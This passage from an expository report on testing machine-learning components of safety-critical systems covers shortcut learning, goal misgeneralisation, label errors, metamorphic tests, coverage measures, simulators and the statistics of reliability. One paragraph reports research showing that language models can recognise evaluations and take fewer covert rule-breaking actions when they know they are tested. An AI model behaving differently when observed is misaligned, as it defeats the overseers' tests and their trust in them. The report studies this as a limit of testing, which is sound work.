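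Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the institutions.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
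| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the balanced group had the worst score on the held-out test and the best score in Indiana. A team that chose among these five networks by their held-out scores would have picked the one that did worst elsewhere.

The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, and the institutions also differed in their patients and in how readily they applied the label. The rise in the held-out scores is firmer evidence, because it is hard to explain unless the networks were using clues to which hospital an image came from. Another network could identify the hospital from a radiograph with an accuracy above 99.9 per cent for both institutions. The hospitals used different metal tokens, which technicians place in the picture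 to mark the patient's left or right side.

Collecting all the data at one hospital would not have removed the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward radiographs from emergency department radiographs every time. The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so the make of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

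### The right reward and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Developers use the reward to specify what they want, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. They use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases in which a trained agent still acts competently in new surroundings but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded.

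Their best-known example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

A tester could easily mistake the results of this experiment for partial success. When *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, repeated it with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. An agent running to the right will often bump into a coin in its path, and a baseline agent, included to estimate how often this happens, got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. The study attributes the small difference to the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive.

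Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, which the training had not settled. In CoinRun, however, the designers had stated exactly what they wanted. So premise 3 can cause problems even where premise 2 fails and the designers have written down their intent in full.

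More varied training largely fixed the CoinRun agent's problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them throughout it. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the problem, whereas the developers of a pedestrian detector have no list of the features that happen to accompany pedestrians in their images.

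### Do newer models take shortcuts?

Most of the networks in these experiments are small by current standards, but research from 2025 and 2026 has looked for the same fault in vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. *PragMatch* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such models, cites 2025 work by Chi and colleagues in which the models answered questions about diagrams better than chance with the diagrams removed. A good score on such questions therefore partly reflects guessing from the text, though the result doesn't prove that the models ignore a diagram when they have one.

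Flaws in the tests are part of the reason a model can pass with the wrong rule. *TopoPerception* (2025) distinguishes accidental regularities in a benchmark's data, such as objects that usually appear together, from questions whose wording gives away the answer. *MVI-Bench* (2025) criticises existing evaluations for checking whether an answer is correct but not whether it is based on what the image shows. It compares models' answers on normal images with their answers on matching misleading ones.

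*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that extra training on synthetic examples to discourage shortcuts made vision-language models better at handling misleading patterns they had not seen before, but reduced their overall performance. The paper suggests that the models may fundamentally depend on shortcuts. The narrow extra training may instead have made them somewhat worse at everything else.

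None of this evidence shows how a current pedestrian detector behaves, and benchmark designers deliberately look for failures. But it weakens the hope that larger models and datasets would eliminate shortcuts, which Geirhos and colleagues had already doubted in 2020. It is harder to find out how much chance affects the rules that today's largest models learn, because training one of them many times would be expensive.

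### Tests that look for shortcuts

Developers can do more than measure accuracy on a random sample. The National Academies committee wants validation to check that a component has not relied on shortcuts. It suggests mutation tests, in which testers change the background of an image or randomly alter inputs that ought to be irrelevant. D'Amour and colleagues call a wider group of such checks "stress tests".

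| Test | What it has caught | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score each subgroup separately | Differences in accuracy between skin types that varied from one identically trained skin-disease network to another | Subgroups that nobody labelled, or that have too few images |
| Score on data from a new source | The pneumonia network's weaker performance in Indiana | Shortcuts that also work at the new source |
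| Change one feature and compare the answers | The star-and-moon network's reliance on position | Features that nobody thought to change |

A model that relies on a shortcut can still pass a test on data from a new source if the misleading feature is common everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that learns to spot the tubes could do well at many hospitals, because treated patients have tubes at all of them. It would be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

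Changing one feature at a time gives more specific evidence. Testers could take 1,000 images of people on zebra crossings, paint out the stripes and run the detector again. If it now misses 300 of the people it found before, it was relying on the stripes, unless the editing left marks that confused it. If its answers don't change, the result is harder to interpret. The network that identified hospitals could do so from most parts of the radiograph. When researchers divided each image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent confidence. Covering the metal token would probably have changed few of its answers, and a tester might have concluded that it was not using any such clue.

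These tests also assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use, which is doubtful for large language models. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, had models distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models were less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being tested. A pedestrian detector could have a cruder version of this fault without any such reasoning. If many of its training images show a standard dummy on a test track, it may learn to recognise the dummy or the track, and then do better in trials there than on a street.

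Each of these tests can rule out particular wrong rules, and design choices can rule out others. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position shortcut in the stars-and-moons example. Zech and colleagues balanced the cases, which removed most of the advantage of identifying the hospital. Developers can therefore exclude many of the dangerous rules they think of, so Premise 3 is too strong if it means they can exclude none. For the rest, they rely on training to produce the intended rule, and the experiments give little reason to expect that it will. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn a substitute goal because it is easier to learn than the intended one.

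### Can anyone read the rule?

If engineers could see what a network responds to, they would not have to guess which features to change. The most common tools for this are heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer. Heatmaps of the hospital-identifying network highlighted the metal tokens, a clue that a tester might never have thought to remove. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes a more reassuring case, in which a visualisation showed that a steering network had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked cars.

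A heatmap shows where in an image a network found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. If a pedestrian detector is given a picture of a woman standing at the kerb, the heatmap might highlight her whole body. An engineer would still not know whether the detector needs to see legs, and so whether it would find her in a wheelchair. Zech and colleagues, who trained a network to detect pneumonia, call such methods inexact. They found by looking through the images themselves that the emergency department's radiographs had inverted colours.

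Mohseni and colleagues add that nobody has proven these methods complete, so an explanation may leave out part of what drives the answer. They say designers mainly use interpretability to improve their networks and seldom to support a safety assessment. The National Academies committee still called for better explanation methods in 2025, and *GridVQA-X* (2026) proposes a framework for evaluating the explanation methods themselves.

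Testers can treat an imperfect explanation as a hypothesis. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report on testing military systems, observes that black-box systems prevent testers from drawing conclusions about situations they haven't tried. It recommends obtaining a model of what causes the system's decisions, then verifying and validating that model. Suppose that, according to an explanation, the pedestrian detector relies on the outline of a head above shoulders. The detector should then find a wheelchair user and may miss someone bent double over a pushchair, and testers can stage both. If predictions like these kept coming true, especially surprising ones, testers would have some reason to trust the explanation for images they had not tried. This would still be weaker than reading the window routine, because the explanation leaves out most of what the detector's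 several million parameters do, and testers would need grounds for thinking that the omitted part doesn't matter.

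## Choosing test inputs and judging outputs without a full specification

Testers have to decide what to try and what counts as a correct result. For the car window, the federal standard largely settles both, since it gives the range of rods and the maximum force. A team testing the pedestrian detector has no such standard, so it has to choose the images itself and find some way to judge the detector's answers.

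### Programs with no answer key

A test oracle is whatever decides whether the output of a test is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) compares real oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is acceptable, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is acceptable. An oracle that passes any car that hits nobody is unsound, because it accepts a car that misses a child by a few centimetres. An oracle that requires the car to stop exactly where a human driver stopped is incomplete, because it rejects many good stops.

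In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if working out the right answer is too difficult in practice. Many such programs are written to find an answer nobody knows, such as the result of a long scientific calculation. One remedy is a pseudo-oracle, a second program that other people write for the same task. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. This works less well for a pedestrian detector, because a second detector trained on the same images may well make the same mistakes.

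A person can usually tell from a photograph whether someone is crossing the road, but nobody can write that judgement down as a program. People therefore have to serve as the oracle for the detector, usually by labelling the test images in advance.

### How good are the labels?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people then checked them. On a test with that many errors, a classifier that was always right would score 96.7 per cent, and one that scored higher would have to reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes. A carmaker can't confirm that its detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 if about 33 in every 1,000 test labels are wrong.

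Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, examined the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a collection of street scenes that researchers use to develop driving systems. The original labels marked 896 pedestrians in a sample of 1,497 images. To make a new set of labels, the researchers had several people mark every human they could find in each image. Eleven people then said whether each figure was a real human, and eleven said what the person was doing. Where they disagreed, the researchers asked more people. A figure's score was the share who saw a human multiplied by the share who saw someone standing, walking or running.

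The researchers then compared the new labels with the original ones. The number of missing pedestrians depended heavily on which figures counted:

| Figures that count as pedestrians | Missing from the original labels |
|---|---|
| Any size, anywhere in the image, score of at least 0.5 | 683 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, outside ignored regions, score of at least 0.5 | 228 |
| At least 25 pixels tall, outside ignored regions, score of at least 0.8 | 97 |
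| At least 40 pixels tall, outside ignored regions, score of at least 0.8 | 42 |

The ignored regions are those the original annotators had marked "don't care". By even the strictest count, the annotators overlooked 42 people, nearly 5 per cent of the number they labelled. The rest of the variation depends on how small or doubtful a figure can be and still count as a pedestrian. For a braking car, that threshold should depend on the camera and the car's speed, so the designers ought to set it in the requirements.

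The scoring rule can give very low scores to the people this detector is most likely to miss. If all eleven annotators recognise a wheelchair user as human, but ten choose "Sitting/Lying down" as her activity, her score is at most 0.09. The same would happen to someone lying in the road. KITTI has a separate class for seated people, so the rule suits the dataset. But if a carmaker used these labels to test emergency braking, it would count a correct warning about a wheelchair user as a false alarm. Adding annotators wouldn't help, because the question itself excludes her.

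Penquitt and colleagues also found that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. When they replaced the two questions with a single one, whether the object was a pedestrian, the answers introduced several hundred new errors.

### Detectors that learn the annotators' habits

A detector can get credit for repeating omissions that its training and test labels share, as with the guide that left out people who had fallen over. A second relabelling project, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how large this effect can be. The researchers relabelled four datasets, including all seven of KITTI's main object classes, and the number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. They then scored the same detectors against the old and new labels using average precision, which rewards a detector for finding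 objects, avoiding false reports and drawing its boxes accurately.

| Detector | Kind | Score on old KITTI labels | Score on new KITTI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Fine-tuned | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | Fine-tuned | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Fine-tuned | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | Open-vocabulary | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that relabelling mostly changed the detectors' scores and left their ranking largely stable. On KITTI, though, Grounding DINO went from far behind the three fine-tuned detectors to well ahead of them. Grounding DINO is an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever a user describes in words, while the fine-tuned detectors had been trained on the dataset's original labels. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned detectors were biased towards the original data. If so, they had learned which objects KITTI's annotators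 tend to leave out, as well as what the objects look like, and both raised their scores on the original labels.

The fall in the scores probably exaggerates the danger. Many of the added objects were small or in regions that KITTI deliberately ignored, and a distant parked car is unlikely to matter to emergency braking. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high confidence, the number missing from KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4 per cent of the original labels. Expert reviewers estimated that the new labels still omit 11.6 per cent of the visible objects.

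Suggestions from labelling software can also influence annotators. When the researchers proposed a class for each object, annotators chose that class more often than they did without a proposal, by nearly 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in one dataset. The researchers found little or no such effect in KITTI. A team that speeds up labelling by showing annotators the detector's guesses should still check for this effect, because those guesses may otherwise influence the labels used to evaluate the detector.

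### When several manoeuvres would be acceptable

Even perfect labels wouldn't settle how the car should drive. A car coming up behind a cyclist can wait or overtake, and it can overtake at many speeds and distances. If testers compare its path with a human driver's, a difference may only mean that the car took another reasonable option.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways tests of self-driving cars go wrong as a result. One is false acceptance, in which the car passes a test that it could have passed by luck. Suppose the car approaches a green light that will stay green until it is through. The car passes the test by keeping its speed, but so would a car that ignores traffic lights. To learn whether the car responds to lights, testers need a situation in which it has to change what it is doing.

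A false rejection occurs when the test demands something that the car couldn't have done. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs

*v*² / 2*a* = 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12 metres

to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a simulated pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. Li and colleagues complain that many methods for generating dangerous scenarios ignore such limits, and then blame the car for accidents that it couldn't avoid.

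They advise keeping tests between these extremes, hard enough that the car must respond and easy enough that some safe response exists. Judging the results still requires an oracle that can accept different safe responses. One option is to replace the single correct path with a safety envelope, a set of written limits within which any path is acceptable.

### Adding rain to the photograph

Testers can sometimes check that two outputs are consistent without knowing whether either is right. A programmer may not know the sine of 37.2 degrees, but she knows it equals the sine of 142.8 degrees. If her routine gives two different answers, it has a fault. Checking outputs this way is called metamorphic testing, and the rule that connects the two outputs is a metamorphic relation. Barr and colleagues treat it as a way of building a partial oracle when no full specification exists.

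For the pedestrian detector, a metamorphic test with rain would go like this:

1. Take a street photograph in which the detector reports a pedestrian, and record where.
2. Use image software to add moderate rain, leaving everything else in place.
3. Run the detector on the rainy version.
4. Record a failure if it no longer reports a pedestrian in roughly the same place.

In symbols, if *T* is the change and the detector finds a pedestrian at position *b* in image *x*, it must also find one at *b* in *T*(*x*). The images need no labels, so a team can run the test on a million photographs straight from its cars. *DeepTest* (Tian et al., 2018) applied a similar test to steering networks from a public self-driving competition and found thousands of cases in which added rain, fog or other changes led to erroneous steering. The test had to allow the steering angle to differ a little between the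 original and changed images, because more than one angle is acceptable.

A metamorphic relation is a piece of design intent written down without consulting the training data. It therefore provides the independent pass criterion that premise 1 requires, but only for the property it describes. A detector that reports a pedestrian everywhere in every image would satisfy the rain relation. The team could catch this fault with another relation, under which the report must disappear when someone paints the pedestrian out. The test would also never include a wheelchair user whom the detector misses in dry weather, because step 1 selects only the pedestrians it has found. The team still needs labels to catch that fault.

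The relation can also be wrong, in which case the test fails a system for behaving properly:

| Change | Relation | When the relation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add rain to the image | The detector still finds the pedestrian | The rain is so heavy that nobody could see the pedestrian |
| Mirror the image | The report moves to the mirrored position | The function reads signs or chooses lanes, since mirroring reverses arrows and the side of the road |
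| Crop the image | The detector still finds the pedestrian | The crop removes most of the pedestrian |
| Make the road wet in a test of the whole car | The car starts to brake at the same point | A wet road lengthens the stopping distance, so the car should brake sooner |

Most of these exceptions are easy to see once someone has pointed them out. Deciding how much rain is too much is harder, and it is a decision about the operational design domain. If the designers want the car to work in any rain that a careful person would drive in, testers could show the altered images to people and keep only those in which people can still see the pedestrian.

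A less obvious weakness is that developers use the same changes in training. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) describes data augmentation, in which developers enlarge a training set by flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring its images in ways that should leave the labels unchanged. A detector trained on artificial rain from a particular program may pass a metamorphic test that uses the same program and still fail in real rain, which also makes roads shiny and puts drops on the lens. Testers should find out which changes the developers used, choose others, and include some photographs of real rain.

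### Running all the code

Choosing the inputs is a separate problem. Software engineers' standard measure of how thoroughly they have done it is structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the instructions that ran at least once, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that occurred. The window's detection routine has one decision, so tests at 2.4 and 2.6 amperes give full branch coverage.

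Coverage is useful mainly for showing which code is untested, since tests can't find a fault in a line they never run. But a test that runs a line may still miss the fault, and coverage provides no oracle for judging the output. Full coverage of the thrust reverser's rule B would include a test with weight on one strut and a slowly turning wheel. The rule would return "air" in that test, as its author intended, so only a tester who had thought of a banked landing on a wet runway would see the problem.

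Structural coverage is almost no use for judging how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies numbers by parameters, adds them up and passes the result on, so any image, even a blank one, runs essentially all of it. A good detector and a dangerous one run the same code with different parameter values.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons, the small units whose outputs feed into one another in a network. Neuron coverage is

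(number of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input) / (total number of neurons)

The argument for neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates, was that a few inputs can run all of a network's code while activating only a minority of its neurons. Higher coverage means the tests have made the network respond in more varied ways, which seems like what a tester should want.

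Researchers have since found little evidence that higher neuron coverage makes a test set better at finding faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues altered methods for generating test images so that they also raised neuron coverage. The resulting test sets exposed fewer failures, contained images that were less natural and drew a more lopsided mix of answers from the networks. A developer who reports 95 per cent neuron coverage has therefore given a safety reviewer very little evidence that the tests are good at finding faults, though other measures of a network's internal activity may still be useful.

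One likely reason is that neuron coverage measures each neuron separately, while a network's answer depends on many neurons at once. If a network has 20 neurons that can each be on or off, two images could be enough to turn on every neuron at least once, which counts as full coverage. Those neurons have up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations of on and off, and the two images test only two of them. A fault in ordinary code is often confined to a few lines, so it makes sense to check whether any test has run them. But a network's tendency to miss people in dark coats is probably spread over a great many parameters that every test image uses.

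### Ten factors with five values each

Testers can instead measure coverage of the conditions the car will drive in. The National Academies committee recommends first dividing everything the system is meant to handle into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway, each in specified weather and traffic. Developers set a target for each scenario, engineer the training data to meet it, and then measure performance on each one separately. This prevents a detector's good results in common scenarios from hiding its failures in a rare, dangerous one, as they could in a single overall score.

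Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, describe a similar step for data. The team turns the operational design domain into a list of attributes, then samples images so that the dataset covers them. For the braking car the attributes might be the weather, the light, the road surface, the street layout and the car's speed, together with the pedestrian's height, clothing, posture, distance and direction of movement. If each of these ten factors has five possible values, the number of combinations is

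5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Ten factors with five values each give about ten million combinations, too many to stage on a test track. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every *pair* of values, such as rain with dark clothing or dark clothing with dusk, instead of every full combination. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, and each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,125. Each test sets all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs of values at once. At least 25 tests are therefore needed, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

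The argument for testing pairs of factors is based on experience with conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined failure records from several kinds of software, including medical device software and a web browser. One or two factors triggered most of the failures, and no failure required more than six.

Tests that cover every pair of values can still miss a hazard that needs three factors together. Suppose the detector fails to detect people only when it is dusk, they are wearing dark clothing and they are bending over. Any three factors have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of values, and 40 tests can include at most 40 of them, so a set of 40 tests that covers every pair leaves out at least 68 per cent of the three-way combinations. Covering all 15,000 three-way combinations would take at least 125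 tests, which is quite feasible in a simulator, but those tests could still miss a hazard that needs four factors.

In conventional software, a combination of settings that triggers a fault will often trigger it every time. But a learned detector might find a man in a dark coat at dusk in one photograph and miss him in the next because he has turned his head. Passing one test for a combination of conditions is weak evidence about other images that fit the same description, and each combination may need hundreds of tests. Mattioli and colleagues warn that validly demonstrating performance could, at worst, require millions of test samples.

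People also choose the factors and values. If the five listed postures are standing, walking, running, bending and crouching, a team could test all 9,765,625 combinations without including anyone lying in the road.

### Can testers skip the easy cases?

Engineers often save effort by testing the hardest case and assuming that easier ones are safe. *Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains why this works for many mechanical properties. A car that can stop in time at 60 kilometres an hour can also do so at 50 and 40, so nobody has to test those speeds. Physical systems tend to respond smoothly, and many of their properties change in only one direction as a condition gets harder, but software isn't guaranteed to behave this way.

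Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots for two properties that most methods for testing self-driving cars assume. They call an autopilot *rational* if passing a hard test implies that it would pass easier ones of the same kind. They call it *determinate* if completing a manoeuvre from some starting point implies that it would also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight autopilots lacked these properties.

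An autopilot that isn't rational might brake correctly for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead, yet hit one who steps out 30 metres ahead because at that distance it tries to drive past. A team that tested only the harder 20-metre case would miss this failure. The researchers conclude that current methods can't give strong enough guarantees, and they recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. Open autopilots may be less polished than commercial ones, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in cars on sale. But it does mean that a carmaker needs to show that its own system has these properties before it counts a few hard tests as covering the easier ones.

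### Simulated streets

Testers turn to simulation because coverage requires many scenes, and many of those are dangerous to stage. A simulator can run a thousand near-collisions overnight without risk to anyone, and can repeat each one with only a coat or a speed changed. The National Academies committee accepts that simulated data is often necessary for rare and dangerous situations, but warns of "sim-to-real shift", a difference between the simulated inputs and those the system will meet in use.

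A simulator can misrepresent how things look, so that its pedestrians are easier or harder to detect than real ones. It can also misrepresent how things behave: its pedestrians may never hesitate or turn back, and its car may brake better than the real one. Li and colleagues mention simulated vehicles with unrealistic acceleration, which can mislead testers about how a car would cope with an emergency.

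In 2026 developers are also using generative world models, which are networks trained on large amounts of video and other recordings to produce new scenes in response to a description or the car's actions. In February the robotaxi company Waymo announced one that generates both camera and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser light) for events as rare as a tornado or an elephant in the road. A world model can draw on recordings of elephants that have nothing to do with driving, whereas an artist building a conventional simulation would have to model the elephant by hand.

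However, a world model is also a learned function, so the doubts about the pedestrian detector apply to it too. Nobody has specified what a correct video of a tornado approaching a junction looks like. If a tester asks for a man in a wheelchair crossing at dusk, the label for the scene comes from the request, but the model may have generated something else, so someone has to check the video. And if the developers trained the world model and the detector on recordings from the same fleet, the training data for both may lack examples of some of the people who use the streets.

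To validate any simulator, a team can record real scenes, rebuild them in simulation and run the detector on both versions. It should compare the results scene by scene. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 real scenes and in 20 of the 1,000 reconstructions. The miss rates match, but if only two scenes are missed in both versions, the simulator has failed to predict 18 of the 20 real failures. A team that used it to find weaknesses would mostly be fixing failures that did not occur in the real scenes.

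This comparison is only possible where real recordings exist. The team wants the simulator mainly for scenes it has never recorded, so it has to assume that agreement on ordinary streets also holds for them. The assumption is fairly safe for a small change, such as moving a filmed pedestrian two metres to the left, but much less safe for a large one, such as adding a tornado.

Simulated failures are therefore easier to use than simulated passes. If the detector misses a generated pedestrian, an engineer can look at the scene, decide whether it is realistic and perhaps stage it on a track. If the detector finds every generated pedestrian in a million scenes, the engineer has no particular scene to check, and how far the result can be trusted depends on how realistic the simulator is.

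### A separate team with its own data

Labels, metamorphic relations, scenario catalogues and simulators all depend on what somebody thought to include. This is the main argument for the separate test-data team that the National Academies committee wants. Conventional safety engineering already separates testers from developers so that people don't have to find fault with their own work. With a learned function, the people who prepare the test data also have to be separate from the developers.

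A test team is more likely to catch the developers' oversights if it chooses test conditions independently. Suppose the developers and the test team each overlook one relevant condition in ten. If their oversights are unrelated, both will overlook only about one condition in a hundred. But if the test team starts from the developers' labelling guide and list of scenarios, it may overlook nearly all the same conditions, in which case its data will add little beyond a larger sample.

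The test team would therefore do better to start from the hazard analysis, and could ask annotators "Should the car brake for this?" instead of "Is this a pedestrian?" The annotators would then have to consider a person lying in the road, a wheelchair user and a child on a scooter, regardless of their labels in the training guide. Where annotators disagree, the designers have probably not decided what they want, and the team can ask them to decide before anyone scores the detector.

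The arrangement is expensive because the company pays for two sets of recordings and labels. The independent test also becomes less informative with repeated use. If the detector misses people under umbrellas, the developers will reasonably add umbrellas to the training data and try again. After several rounds, they have fitted the detector to the test team's choices as well as their own, and a good score is no longer much evidence of how it performs in conditions that both teams overlooked. The test team then has to collect new images, preferably without telling the developers where.

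## What the amount of testing can show

Suppose the test team has gathered new images of wheelchair users, and the detector finds everyone in them. The team still has to decide whether it has tried enough images. If it treats the test as measuring a failure rate, it can use statistics to answer that question fairly exactly.

### No misses in 300 images

Let *p* be the detector's true miss rate, the share of wheelchair users it would miss in use. If each image is an independent trial, the chance of no misses in *n* images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies

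(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 3/*n* is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials without a failure. To support a claim that the detector misses at most 1 per cent of wheelchair users, the team needs about 300 images and no misses. Finding all ten wheelchair users in the earlier test would have supported a bound of only 26 per cent, using the exact formula because the approximation is less accurate with so few trials.

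The 95 per cent figure means that a detector that misses more than 1 per cent of wheelchair users would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a detector that passed is 95 per cent likely to miss 1 per cent or fewer, because that likelihood also depends on how plausible such a low miss rate was before the test.

A test that allows no misses is hard to pass, even for a good detector. A detector that misses 0.5 per cent of wheelchair users, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 300 images without a miss. If it misses one, the upper bound on its miss rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the team would have needed about 470 images to support the same claim. A sensible team therefore plans a larger test and decides in advance how many misses it will accept.

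### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to whole cars in *Driving to safety*. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

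That is the easiest of the comparisons Kalra and Paddock considered, because it assumes that no failures occur. They also calculated the miles needed for two more realistic aims:

| Aim, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
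| Measure a rate of this size to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the cars are 20 per cent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances are so long because precision depends on the number of failures observed. Measuring a failure rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 failures, and human drivers cover 8.8 billion miles for every 96 deaths. Safer cars are harder to measure because they must drive farther to produce the same number of failures. If they were only 5 per cent better than human drivers, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles.

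The figure for human drivers is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported. The death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a long test might end up comparing the system with drivers of an earlier decade.

"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. Its arithmetic still holds, but 100 cars is no longer a large fleet. On the same schedule, 2,500 cars would drive 275 million miles in about six months. Large fleets have made the death rate easier to measure, but companies usually build them to carry paying passengers, so most of the measurement happens after release.

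### Three billion hours

Aircraft makers work to a stricter limit, usually one failure per billion flight hours for an airliner system whose failure would be catastrophic. By the rule of three, supporting that limit would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running.

In 1993 two papers argued that testers had no practical way to avoid needing so much testing. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear on one test rig, and 114 years on 10,000 rigs.

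Some engineers had hoped to test a program, repair each bug and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the remaining bugs would cause failures less and less often, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

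Others had proposed redundancy. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails on one input in a million, then two of them should almost never fail together if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A test of reasonable length also cannot establish independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, their estimate of the system's failure rate would be about 300 times too low.

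The same reasoning applies to a car that brakes automatically and has radar as a backup for its camera. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the designers may hope that both miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million. But someone lying flat in the road could look unfamiliar to the camera and also give a weak radar echo. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure by testing, the team would need about three million encounters with pedestrians without a joint miss.

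Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of testing for the same target. Emergency braking does not qualify, even though a car seldom needs it, because the detector examines many images every second and a mistake on any of them could cause a needless stop.

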